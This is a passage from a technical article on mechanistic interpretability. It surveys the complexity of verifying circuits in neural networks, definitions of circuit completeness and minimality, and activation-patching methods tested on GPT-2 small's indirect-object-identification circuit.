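| Patching it produces the chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

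Small changes to the formula network give the entries in the last column. For ablation, the model computes max(0, s − f), where s is a neuron that always outputs 1. Ablating s replaces the output 1 − f with 0, so the output changes on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For patching, we patch the idle path and let everything else vary.

Some hard problems become manageable when a quantity k is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time g(k) · nᶜ, where g may grow arbitrarily fast and c is a constant. The search for sufficient circuits is W[1]-hard, and so probably not fixed-parameter tractable, when k is the depth of the model, its number of inputs or outputs, the size of its weights, or the size of the circuit. The friendship network shows why, since it has four layers, one input and one output however many users there are. The conjecture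 that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable used to follow from the exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis has been disproved, so the conjecture remains open but has one fewer argument in its favour.

Finding an approximately smallest circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any desired percentage of its size. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic approximation, including by algorithms that are right with high probability.

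The difficulty of a global check comes from the number of inputs. With n binary inputs, one can check a global claim by running both the model and the circuit on all 2ⁿ input combinations, so a network with ten such inputs is easy to check even if it has a billion neurons. Searching for a circuit is hard even in networks with one input, because the search has to choose among subsets of neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues marked several entries in their 2025 table of results as open. One is the complexity of finding, for a single input, a sufficient circuit of any size that contains no smaller sufficient circuit. Another concerns "gnostic" neurons, which respond strongly to every input in one set and to none in another. Finding them takes polynomial time when the inputs are listed, but the complexity of the global version is open. AI systems settled many open problems in 2026, but apparently not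 these as of early December.

### Does the gap explain interpretability illusions?

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the difference between local and global complexity partly explains interpretability illusions. Methods for finding circuits run in polynomial time and can make a circuit match the model on the inputs they test, but they don't guarantee that it matches on other inputs. A polynomial-time method that guaranteed a small and globally faithful circuit would solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem in polynomial time.

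*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of such a gap, though for inputs rather than internal components. The system classifies handwritten digits, reading each image as sixteen blocks that each take one of four values. Simas asked how many blocks must be kept for their values to determine the classifier's answer. Eleven were enough for 510 distinct test images, but the minimum over all 4¹⁶ possible images (about 4.3 billion) was fifteen. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that differ in a block the smaller set leaves out and receive different answers. Simas also proved that checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete in general when a compact program computes the system's decisions.

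The explanation accounts better for why illusions can go unnoticed than for why they arise. A circuit can match the model on a short list of prompts and fail elsewhere because the list was too narrow, and this would happen even if P equalled NP. Some illusions are also easy to expose. Nainani and colleagues wrote a few hundred prompts in which both names occur twice and found that the IOI circuit behaves differently from GPT-2 small on them. They needed a good guess about where to look, not an exponential search. The complexity results apply when nobody has such a guess, and they imply that no efficient procedure can always substitute for one.

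### Do the results apply to trained networks?

coNP-completeness describes only the worst case, and a network built from a logical formula is nothing like GPT-2, so most networks that people actually train could still be easy to check. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact checking can remain hard when a little random noise is added to the weights. At least for small amounts of noise, this refutes the argument that hard networks depend on very precise weights and would become easy to check with the kind of noise that training produces.

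Soltanalian's networks have one hidden layer, and every hidden neuron has at most three inputs. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and each receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The task is to decide whether the output ever exceeds a threshold. Checking agreement within a tolerance is the same task when the circuit is an idle path. The proof uses formulas for which either some assignment satisfies all m brackets or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false. Even telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The network's largest output differs between the two cases by an amount that grows in proportion to m. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m but is smaller, so the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 brackets.

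Therefore, no exact method has a polynomial expected running time on noisy versions of every network unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Few computer scientists expect that to be true. Soltanalian points out that the result does not show that trained networks are usually hard. An adversary still chooses the wiring and the approximate weights, and training may never produce a similar network.

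Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure but think the evidence so far is against it, because methods for finding circuits often return ones that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. These failures are some evidence about how hard it is to find circuits, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to check them, since a method can return a bad circuit whose failure is easy to demonstrate. The theorems cannot settle how hard global checks are for typical trained networks, which is an empirical question.

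Complexity theory describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, so its results don't directly apply to one network of a fixed size. Strictly speaking, the question of whether one particular circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on every prompt has a trivial algorithm. Either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, but we don't know which. A short proof of agreement may also exist for this circuit even if no method finds such proofs for all circuits. Still, because of the theorems, nobody should expect a general-purpose tool that stays fast as models grow. GPT-2 also has too many possible inputs to test them all, since it reads up to 1,024 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length prompts. The theorems are no obstacle for small models. The transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers have 16.8 million possible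 inputs, and a computer can run them all.

A third worry is that Adolfi and colleagues prove their theorems for MLPs with single neurons as nodes, while most circuits in language models consist of attention heads. They reply that transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to neuron-level circuits in transformers. Using whole blocks as nodes does not make a global check easier, because the neurons that compute the formula could all be inside blocks that the circuit leaves out. The size of the nodes affects how many circuits there are to search through, but not the number of inputs.

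A transformer can also read the formula's variables from an ordinary prompt. Suppose the prompt has n tokens, each "true" or "false", and the transformer omits the rescaling steps that real transformers apply between blocks. If the i-th token is "true", an early MLP block writes a 1 into the i-th entry of the residual stream at that position. A head that attends equally to all positions then copies these entries to the last position, divided by n. Later MLP blocks multiply them by n and compute the neurons for the brackets and for f. If the circuit leaves out those later blocks, it agrees with the model on all 2ⁿ prompts exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The residual stream needs at least n entries, so formulas with more variables require larger transformers.

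Language models also tend to use smooth functions in place of max(0, s), which can make exact checks on real-valued inputs even harder. Wurm notes that with the usual S-shaped functions, several such problems are at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution in real numbers. A counterexample may then have no short description. This problem doesn't arise when the inputs are prompts, because a counterexample is then a list of tokens, which is always a short description. However, an exact comparison must also specify the computer's numerical precision.

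### Networks that are easier to check

The check is easy for a network without nonlinear functions, though such a network can't do much. Its neurons only multiply and add, so it computes Wx + v for some matrix W and vector v. Any circuit in it, under fixed replacement values, computes a function of the same form. The two agree on every real input exactly when their matrices and vectors are equal, and these can be computed and compared in polynomial time.

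Networks with one hidden layer are manageable if they have few inputs. Each neuron max(0, s) switches on along a flat boundary in the space of inputs, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. N such boundaries divide an n-dimensional space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k boundaries out of N. Inside each region the network is linear, so a linear program can check it there. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, turn this into an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons, as long as the number of inputs stays fixed.

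Comparing a circuit with its model is slightly easier than the general case here. The neurons in the only hidden layer read the inputs directly, so ablating some of them does not affect the others. When we subtract the circuit's output from the model's, the circuit's neurons cancel, and only the neurons outside the circuit create boundaries between regions. With 100 such neurons and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 regions to check. With ten inputs, there are at most about 19 trillion. GPT-2 small represents each token by 768 numbers, so the method is impractical there, and even a two-layer network would be very different from a transformer.

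The running time probably has to grow steeply with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces a version of the mutual-friends problem to questions about two-layer networks whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to the size of the group. If an algorithm could answer these questions in time that grew exponentially only with the number of inputs, and as a fixed power of the number of neurons, W[1]-hard problems would be fixed-parameter tractable.

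Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of these minima. The running time is again polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but rewriting a deep network can make it exponentially larger, so the check can still take exponential time in the size of the original network.

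Structure can also help when there are many possible inputs, as in Simas's digit classifier. The classifier is a decision tree, which tests the values of blocks in sequence and ends in a leaf that holds the answer. Each leaf covers a "box" of images, defined by the values it allows for each block. To check whether some blocks can be removed, a program only has to compare pairs of leaves with different answers. If two such leaves share an allowed value for every remaining block, then two images that need different answers look the same after the removal. If no pair overlaps, the removal is safe for all 4.3 billion images. The program never has to list the images, and the number of pairs is at most the square of the number of leaves.

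Simas adds that a known symmetry, or a known way to split a system into independent parts, can also let such checks run in polynomial time, but that finding this structure and confirming it exists is separate work. Someone who builds a system can record its structure from the start, whereas an interpretability researcher usually has to look for it in an already trained network.

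## Checking that nothing is missing and nothing is superfluous

A circuit can match the model on every prompt and still describe it badly, because it may leave out a backup mechanism or include parts that do nothing. To detect either flaw, a checker has to test what happens when some of the components are removed. A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, so these checks can take exponential time even on a single prompt.

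### Two definitions of completeness

Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either of them works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. They therefore call a circuit C complete if the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every subset K of C. Here F is the average logit difference, and C \ K and M \ K are the circuit and the model with K ablated as well. For K = C₁ nothing is left of the circuit, while the model still answers correctly by using C₂, so the score is large.

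Later papers often ask only that ablating the circuit destroy the behaviour. Arora and colleagues define completeness as

(m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

which is the normalised faithfulness score of the complement. The best value is 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the opposite scale, on which values near 1 are good. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls this property necessity instead, and keeps the word "completeness" for circuits that contain everything that affects the behaviour under some ablation of the model.

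The numerator of this formula is, up to its sign, the incompleteness score for K = C. The later definition is therefore quick to check, because it tests one subset, whereas the original tests all of them. It still shows that C₁ is incomplete, because the model works without C₁. But it can miss a backup component if the behaviour also depends on a component that has no backup. Suppose a model needs component g and at least one of a and b. The circuit {g, a} is faithful, and ablating it destroys the behaviour because the model needs g. The circuit therefore gets a perfect score although b is missing. The original definition detects the omission with K = {a}, because removing a leaves the circuit with only g, so it fails, while the model still works using g and b.

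Real models seem to have such bottlenecks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 20 highest-ranked edges in GPT-2 and three larger models, and faithfulness fell below 0.1 in all four, although the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour were often large. A circuit that contained those 20 edges would probably pass the later test whatever else it left out. The test also needs a control, since removing enough of any network will break it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) provides one. It trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. On IOI, median accuracy was 52% after removing the circuit's edges and 98% after removing an equal number of random edges.

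### Searching 67 million subsets

The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so there are 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 possible subsets K. Wang and colleagues considered trying them all intractable. If testing one subset on a thousand prompts takes one second, testing them all would take one processor about two years. A thousand processors could finish in 19 hours, so a large laboratory could do it today. But each additional head doubles the work, and a circuit of 50 heads would take the same thousand processors about 36,000 years.

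The team looked for subsets with high incompleteness scores by trying ten random subsets, each class of heads as a whole, and ten runs of a greedy search. The greedy search starts with an empty subset K, draws ten random heads from the rest of the circuit, adds the one with the largest effect to K, and repeats. (The text describes the effect as the increase in the incompleteness score, but the pseudocode uses the change in the circuit's own score.) The random subsets and the classes gave only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. One of these subsets consists of two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. Because the subsets mix classes, it is hard to tell from them what the circuit lacks.

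Because a single bad subset K proves that a circuit is incomplete, passing an easy version of the test is only weak evidence that it is complete. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), for instance, uses only whole classes as K. The IOI circuit had passed the same test before the greedy search showed that it was incomplete.

Easy versions of the completeness test can still rule out worse circuits. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the Negative and Backup Name Movers and a few other heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the full circuit, but testing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

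Searches that ablate one edge at a time tend to produce incomplete circuits. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing, and the search discards it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls such a pair an OR gate and finds that standard searches recover OR gates only partly, and that one method misses them entirely. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) added likely backup components to a circuit in GPT-2 small whose incompleteness was 0.47, and this reduced it by between 0.21 and 0.27.

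### Testing a chosen group for redundancy

Adolfi and colleagues study a related problem that they call circuit robustness. Given a model, one input, a set H of neurons and a number k, the problem is to decide whether the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons of H we ablate. They prove that this problem is coNP-complete.

The formula network from the discussion of global claims shows why. We replace the inputs x, y and z with three neurons that always output 1, and let H be the set of these neurons. Ablating a neuron makes its variable false, so the eight subsets of H correspond to the eight assignments. If the formula is true when all variables are true, we already know it is satisfiable. Otherwise the intact model outputs 0, and with k = 3 the model is robust exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

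The same network shows that checking completeness in the original sense is coNP-complete on a single input. Let the circuit consist of the three variable neurons and the idle path. It outputs 0 whichever K we remove from it, because zero ablation has switched off the neurons that evaluate the formula. The model outputs 1 whenever the remaining variable neurons form a satisfying assignment. The circuit and the model therefore agree for every K exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

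Robustness is, however, fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H. A program can try all 2^|H| subsets, and the size of the model affects only the time each run takes. At 2,000 short runs of GPT-2 small per second, testing all 2,048 subsets of the eleven Name Movers and Backup Name Movers takes about a second per prompt. Twenty heads would take nine minutes, and forty would take 17 years. A small k also helps, since testing all 497,785 ways to ablate at most three of the model's 144 heads takes about four minutes. But Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem remains hard in general when depth or the number of inputs is small.

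A researcher who suspects that certain heads back each other up can therefore determine whether they do for a given prompt, with no sampling error. The result does not cover heads outside H, so the researcher still needs a reason to suspect the right heads.

### Four kinds of minimality

Wang and colleagues use a lenient test for superfluous parts in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A head v passes if ablating it on top of some set K of other heads in the circuit changes the circuit's score. They list a suitable K for each of the 26 heads, so anyone can check the claim by computing two scores per head. Two Backup Name Movers pass with a change from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's logit difference. Head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), a Name Mover, passes because ablating it after the other two Name Movers raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post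 on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper's formal versions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality can all give counterintuitive results.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four other kinds of minimality, each at least as strict as the one before. A faithful circuit is

- quasi-minimal if removing some single component makes it unfaithful (a notion they take from Adolfi and colleagues);
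- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful;
- subset-minimal if removing any components, one or several, makes it unfaithful;
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the model has fewer components.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1. Six nodes feed into an exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

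- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Two equal values cancel in an XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A removed node contributes 0. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

| Circuit | Quasi | Local | Subset | Cardinal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six nodes | Yes | No | No | No | Removing v₁ breaks it, removing v₆ does not |
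| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Yes | Yes | No | No | Every single removal breaks it, but v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| v₂, v₄ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither node is enough alone |
| v₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One node computes x₂ |

Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes to illustrate quasi-minimality. That circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one node either removes v₁ or leaves another node without its partner.

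Stricter kinds of minimality require more faithfulness checks. Binary search is enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit. It puts the model's n components in order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is faithful, it removes half of what remains; otherwise, it restores half of the removed components. It continues until it finds a faithful circuit that becomes unfaithful when the next component is removed. To find a locally minimal circuit, a greedy search goes through the components one by one and removes each one the circuit can lose while staying faithful. It repeats these passes until it can't remove any more components.

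| Search | Faithfulness checks | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | GPT-2 small, 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search (quasi-minimal) | log₂ n, rounded up | 8 | 15 |
| One greedy pass (meets a quasi-minimal circuit on the way) | n | 144 | 32,491 |
| Repeated passes (locally minimal) | At most n(n + 1)/2 | 10,440 | 528 million |

Automated searches typically remove one component at a time. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this makes them well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which need to have only one essential component. The circuits they return can therefore be useful but still contain many superfluous parts.

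Testing whether a faithful circuit of 26 heads is locally minimal takes 26 further checks. Testing subset-minimality may take a check for each of the circuit's 67 million subsets, and testing cardinal minimality may take one for each of the roughly 8 × 10²⁷ sets of fewer than 26 heads in the whole model. Each check is a batch of runs if the faithfulness claim is local, but a coNP-complete problem if it is global.

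The difference between single and joint removals also appears in language models. In the median IOI circuit of *Circuit Condensation*, only 15% of edges mattered individually. The other 85% may not all be removable together, since some may replace each other. Seven of the circuits were small enough to try every subset, and five of those seven contained a smaller faithful circuit.

### When single removals are enough

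Faithfulness is monotone if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. Suppose removing any single component from C makes it unfaithful, but some smaller circuit S inside C is faithful. Some component i is in C but not in S. C without i still contains S, so by monotonicity it is faithful, which contradicts the assumption.

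For the IOI circuit, monotonicity would reduce the number of checks from 67 million to 26. It would also make a single greedy pass sufficient, because a component that the search could not remove early on would still be necessary after other components were removed.

The usual tests of faithfulness are not monotone, because models contain components that suppress the right answer. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit without head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, has a logit difference of 3.27. This is 0.29 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit is faithful at a tolerance of 0.3. Restoring the head lowers the logit difference to 3.10 according to the main text, or 2.62 according to the appendix, both outside the tolerance. Adding all the remaining heads makes the circuit faithful again, because the result is the full model. Similarly, in the XOR network, v₁ is faithful alone but not together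 with v₂.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their stricter requirement, patching robustness, is monotone under certain conditions. The requirement must hold for every input z in some set Z when the components outside the circuit take their activations from any input z′ in a set Z′ that includes Z. The activations that occur on Z′ must also be "closed under concatenation", which means that if some components take their values from one input in Z′ and the rest from another, the mixture is what the model produces on some third input in Z′. Adding a component to the circuit switches that component from its value on z′ to its value on z. By closure, the smaller circuit already had to pass with this mixture as the replacement, so the larger one also passes.

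Closure is a strong condition. If one neuron copies another, no input produces the mixture in which the first is 0 and the second is 1. In an MLP with every neuron as a component, the first layer determines all later ones, so closure can hold only if the later activations never change. The digit classifier that Hadad and colleagues use in their minimality experiments is such an MLP. Closure is sufficient but not necessary for their test to be monotone, so the test could still be monotone there, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

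### Proving that no smaller circuit exists

Even with monotonicity, a subset-minimal circuit need not be the smallest. If a network works whenever either component p works or components q and r both work, then {q, r} is subset-minimal, but {p} is smaller. Simas proves that this cannot happen when we are looking for the inputs a system needs and every combination of input values is possible. The intersection of any two sufficient sets of inputs is then also sufficient, so the individually necessary inputs form the unique smallest sufficient set.

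Hadad and colleagues instead use blocking sets, which are sets of components that overlap with every faithful circuit. If faithfulness is monotone, one check identifies a blocking set, because a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the whole model leaves an unfaithful circuit. Any circuit that contains a component from every blocking set is then faithful, because the components missing from an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set. The smallest faithful circuits are therefore exactly the smallest sets that contain a component from every blocking set, called minimum hitting sets. Finding one is NP-hard, but existing solvers often manage it in practice.

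A few blocking sets can be enough to prove that a given circuit is as small as possible. In the model that needs g and either a or b, both {g} and {a, b} are blocking sets. They share no components, so every faithful circuit has at least two components, and none is smaller than {g, a}. In general, the size of a smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In experiments by Hadad and colleagues, the bound from blocking sets of at most three components equalled the size of some circuits, which proves that those circuits are as small as possible if the test is monotone. The argument fails without monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing v₁ from the whole model makes it unfaithful, but v₂ and v₄ form a faithful circuit without v₁, so {v₁} is not a blocking set.

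## Activation patching and ablation as tests of a circuit

Researchers measure faithfulness, completeness and minimality with the same kind of experiment, in which they replace some of a model's activations, run the model and examine the output. Each run takes little compute, but interpreting the output is harder, because its meaning depends on which values the researcher puts in and which parts of the model receive them.

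### One prompt, three runs

TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, an introduction to a software library for inspecting language models, applies activation patching to one IOI prompt in GPT-2 small. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt that starts "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and the program saves the activations. The right answer is "John", and John's logit minus Mary's is 4.276.
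2. In the corrupted run, the prompt has "John gave" instead of "Mary gave". The right answer is now "Mary", and the same difference is −2.738.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the program overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

The score of the patch is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

so 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. A patched difference of 0.769 would score 3.507/7.014 = 0.5. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, relate such experiments to causal mediation analysis, where the change in output from setting an intermediate value by hand is called an indirect effect.

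TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* patches the residual stream at each of the 17 token positions at the start of each of the 12 layers, which takes 204 patched runs. In the early layers, only the second "Mary" matters. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last token. The notebook next patches single heads, and then parts of heads. The heads in layers 7 and 8 matter because of the information they move, while the important earlier and later heads matter because of where they attend.

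Of the 204 results, 120 are known in advance to be exactly 0. These come from patches at the first ten positions. The two prompts are identical up to the second name, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at those ten positions are the same in both runs. The Previous Token heads of the IOI circuit act at one of them, the token after the first mention of the repeated name. Patching these heads there can therefore have no effect with this pair of prompts, however important the heads are.

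Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching only traces the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the second name traces which name is repeated, while replacing it with a third name also traces whether any name is repeated. They recommend small prompt changes when exploring a model, and prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis when confirming a circuit.

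A patch can also raise the score by damaging the model. If it leaves both names with equal logits, the logit difference is 0 and the score is 2.738/7.014 = 0.39. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the logit difference to other measures, but advise looking at the two logits separately to catch such cases.

### Restoring clean values and inserting corrupted ones

The notebook uses denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also use noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain the behaviour.

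The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. One model outputs 1 if at least one of them does, and a second model outputs 1 only if both do.

| Patch | Output of "A or B" | Output of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | Stays 1 | Falls to 0 |
| Corrupt A and B in the clean run | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
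| Restore A in the corrupted run | Rises to 1 | Stays 0 |
| Restore A and B in the corrupted run | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 |

Corrupting one component at a time has no effect in the "or" model, just as single-edge searches miss OR gates, and restoring one component at a time has no effect in the "and" model. Parts of GPT-2 small behave like the "or" model because backup heads compensate when another head is removed, although usually only partly.

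Sufficiency in this sense is weak. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's saved value recovers the answer, because that value already depends on the head's output. The experiment has found a cross-section of the circuit, a point that all the relevant information passes through, but it does not show that the head is unnecessary.

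To test a complete circuit, a researcher can patch either the circuit or its complement, in either direction. Miller and colleagues list the four combinations:

| Prompt | Part replaced | Replacement values | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Circuit | Corrupted | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Circuit | Clean | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Complement | Corrupted | The behaviour survives |
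| Corrupted | Complement | Clean | The behaviour stays absent |

Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run is a more lenient test than corrupting the rest of the network in a clean run. A restored head sends its clean output to every later component, and those outside the circuit can help produce the answer. If the rest of the network is corrupted instead, information from the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

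### Nodes, edges and paths

Node patching replaces a component's output for every component that reads it, while edge patching replaces it for only one of them. Suppose heads B and C both read a sum that includes 3 from head A. Changing A's output to 1 lowers both inputs by 2, whereas patching only the edge from A to B lowers B's input by 2 and leaves C's unchanged. Path patching applies the change along a chain of edges, such as from A through B to the output, though some papers also use the name for patching a single edge.

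Patching individual edges can distinguish mechanisms that look the same under node patching. Suppose corrupting node A lowers the score. A may act only through node B, or it may act directly on the output while B receives A's output and adjusts the strength of the signal. Patching the direct edge from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched GPT-2 small's heads one at a time on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using logit difference as the measure, they detected only one of the three Name Movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used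 path patching on CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small. Working backwards from its answers to questions about what is in a box, they traced four groups of heads that pass information to one another.

An exact patch takes one forward run. Assuming 2,000 short runs of GPT-2 small per second, patching everything once on a single prompt takes:

| What the researcher patches, one at a time | Patched runs | Time |
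|---|---|---|
| Every head and MLP block | 156 | 0.08 seconds |
| Every edge, with queries, keys and values separate | 32,491 | 16 seconds |
| Every path from input to output | About 10¹⁷ | 1.5 million years |

A model with 24 such layers instead of 12 would have about 10³⁴ paths.

Testing one given circuit takes much less computation than testing every part separately, because a single patched run per prompt replaces the whole complement at once. This also works at the level of edges, because a program can calculate a separate input for each component. A single run may not be enough for claims about paths. If a head lies on one path that the circuit keeps and another that it drops, the program needs two versions of the head's output, one computed from real inputs and one from replaced inputs. Later components may need a version for every combination, and in the worst case the number of versions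 grows exponentially with depth. Versions with the same inputs can share a computation, so testing a claim about a few paths can still take little computation.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Patching every edge takes a lot of computation in large models, particularly for methods that search for circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, a search that starts at the output, patches the incoming edges one by one and keeps the important ones. It needs a forward pass for every edge it considers.

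Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, describes a faster method that estimates all patches from two forward runs and one backward run. The backward run calculates gradients, which give the rate at which the score changes when each activation changes slightly. The estimated effect of a patch is

(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient.

A backward run takes about as much compute as two forward runs, so the total is equivalent to about four forward runs. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward runs. The estimate is therefore about 30,000 times faster than patching them all individually.

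The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the score is max(0, a − 1), and a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Restoring a to 3 raises the score from 0 to 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so the method estimates an effect of 0 and misses the component. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, the gradient is 1 at seven points and 0 at three, which gives an estimate of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 but requires ten backward runs.

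On IOI, Nanda found that the simple estimate works well for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys and values. It works badly for the residual stream and the first MLP block, where a patch changes a large part of the input to later layers. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses, then testing them with exact methods. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, took this approach to search for neurons that do arithmetic in three Llama models. They used gradients to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, then reranked those with exact patching.

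### Adding up single patches

Gradient estimates also treat every component's effect as independent of the others. Exact patching has a similar problem if a researcher measures effects one at a time and adds them up. Suppose head B normally copies the output of an earlier head A, both output 0 on the clean prompt, and the score contains the term a(b − a), where a and b are the outputs of A and B. Patching A to 1 makes B output 1 as well, so the term is 0. Patching B to 3 leaves A at 0, so the term is again 0. The term changes only if the researcher patches both heads at once. With a = 1 and b = 3, it is 2.

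Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much single patches can leave undetermined. They considered scores that are polynomials of degree at most three in the heads' outputs, where each head depends linearly on the earlier ones. With two heads, such a polynomial has 10 free coefficients, and single patches leave 3 of the 10 dimensions undetermined (30%). With five heads, they leave 40 of 56 undetermined (71.4%).

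In real models, single patches never missed an interaction of this kind completely across 185 experiments on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. But in 171 of them, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the team patched both layers together. The team then tested one connection in the IOI circuit directly. Changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of a Name Mover by a median of only 2.62% when they held the Name Mover's own output fixed in each comparison, so adding the two effects is a good approximation there. The team treats this result as exploratory, partly because the comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

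### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. The last column shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they tested the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean |
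| Token positions | All, or specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
| Set replaced | Circuit, or complement | Complement |

Researchers must also choose an output measure. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers, each of which had used a different combination of these choices. To find out how much the choices matter, they took published circuits and changed only the test.

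The IOI circuit had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Its score moved as follows:

| Change to the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower (statistically significant for nodes, not for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
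| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher |

The most troubling score came from edge ablation at specific token positions. This test best fits the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, but the median score was well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points in some tests.

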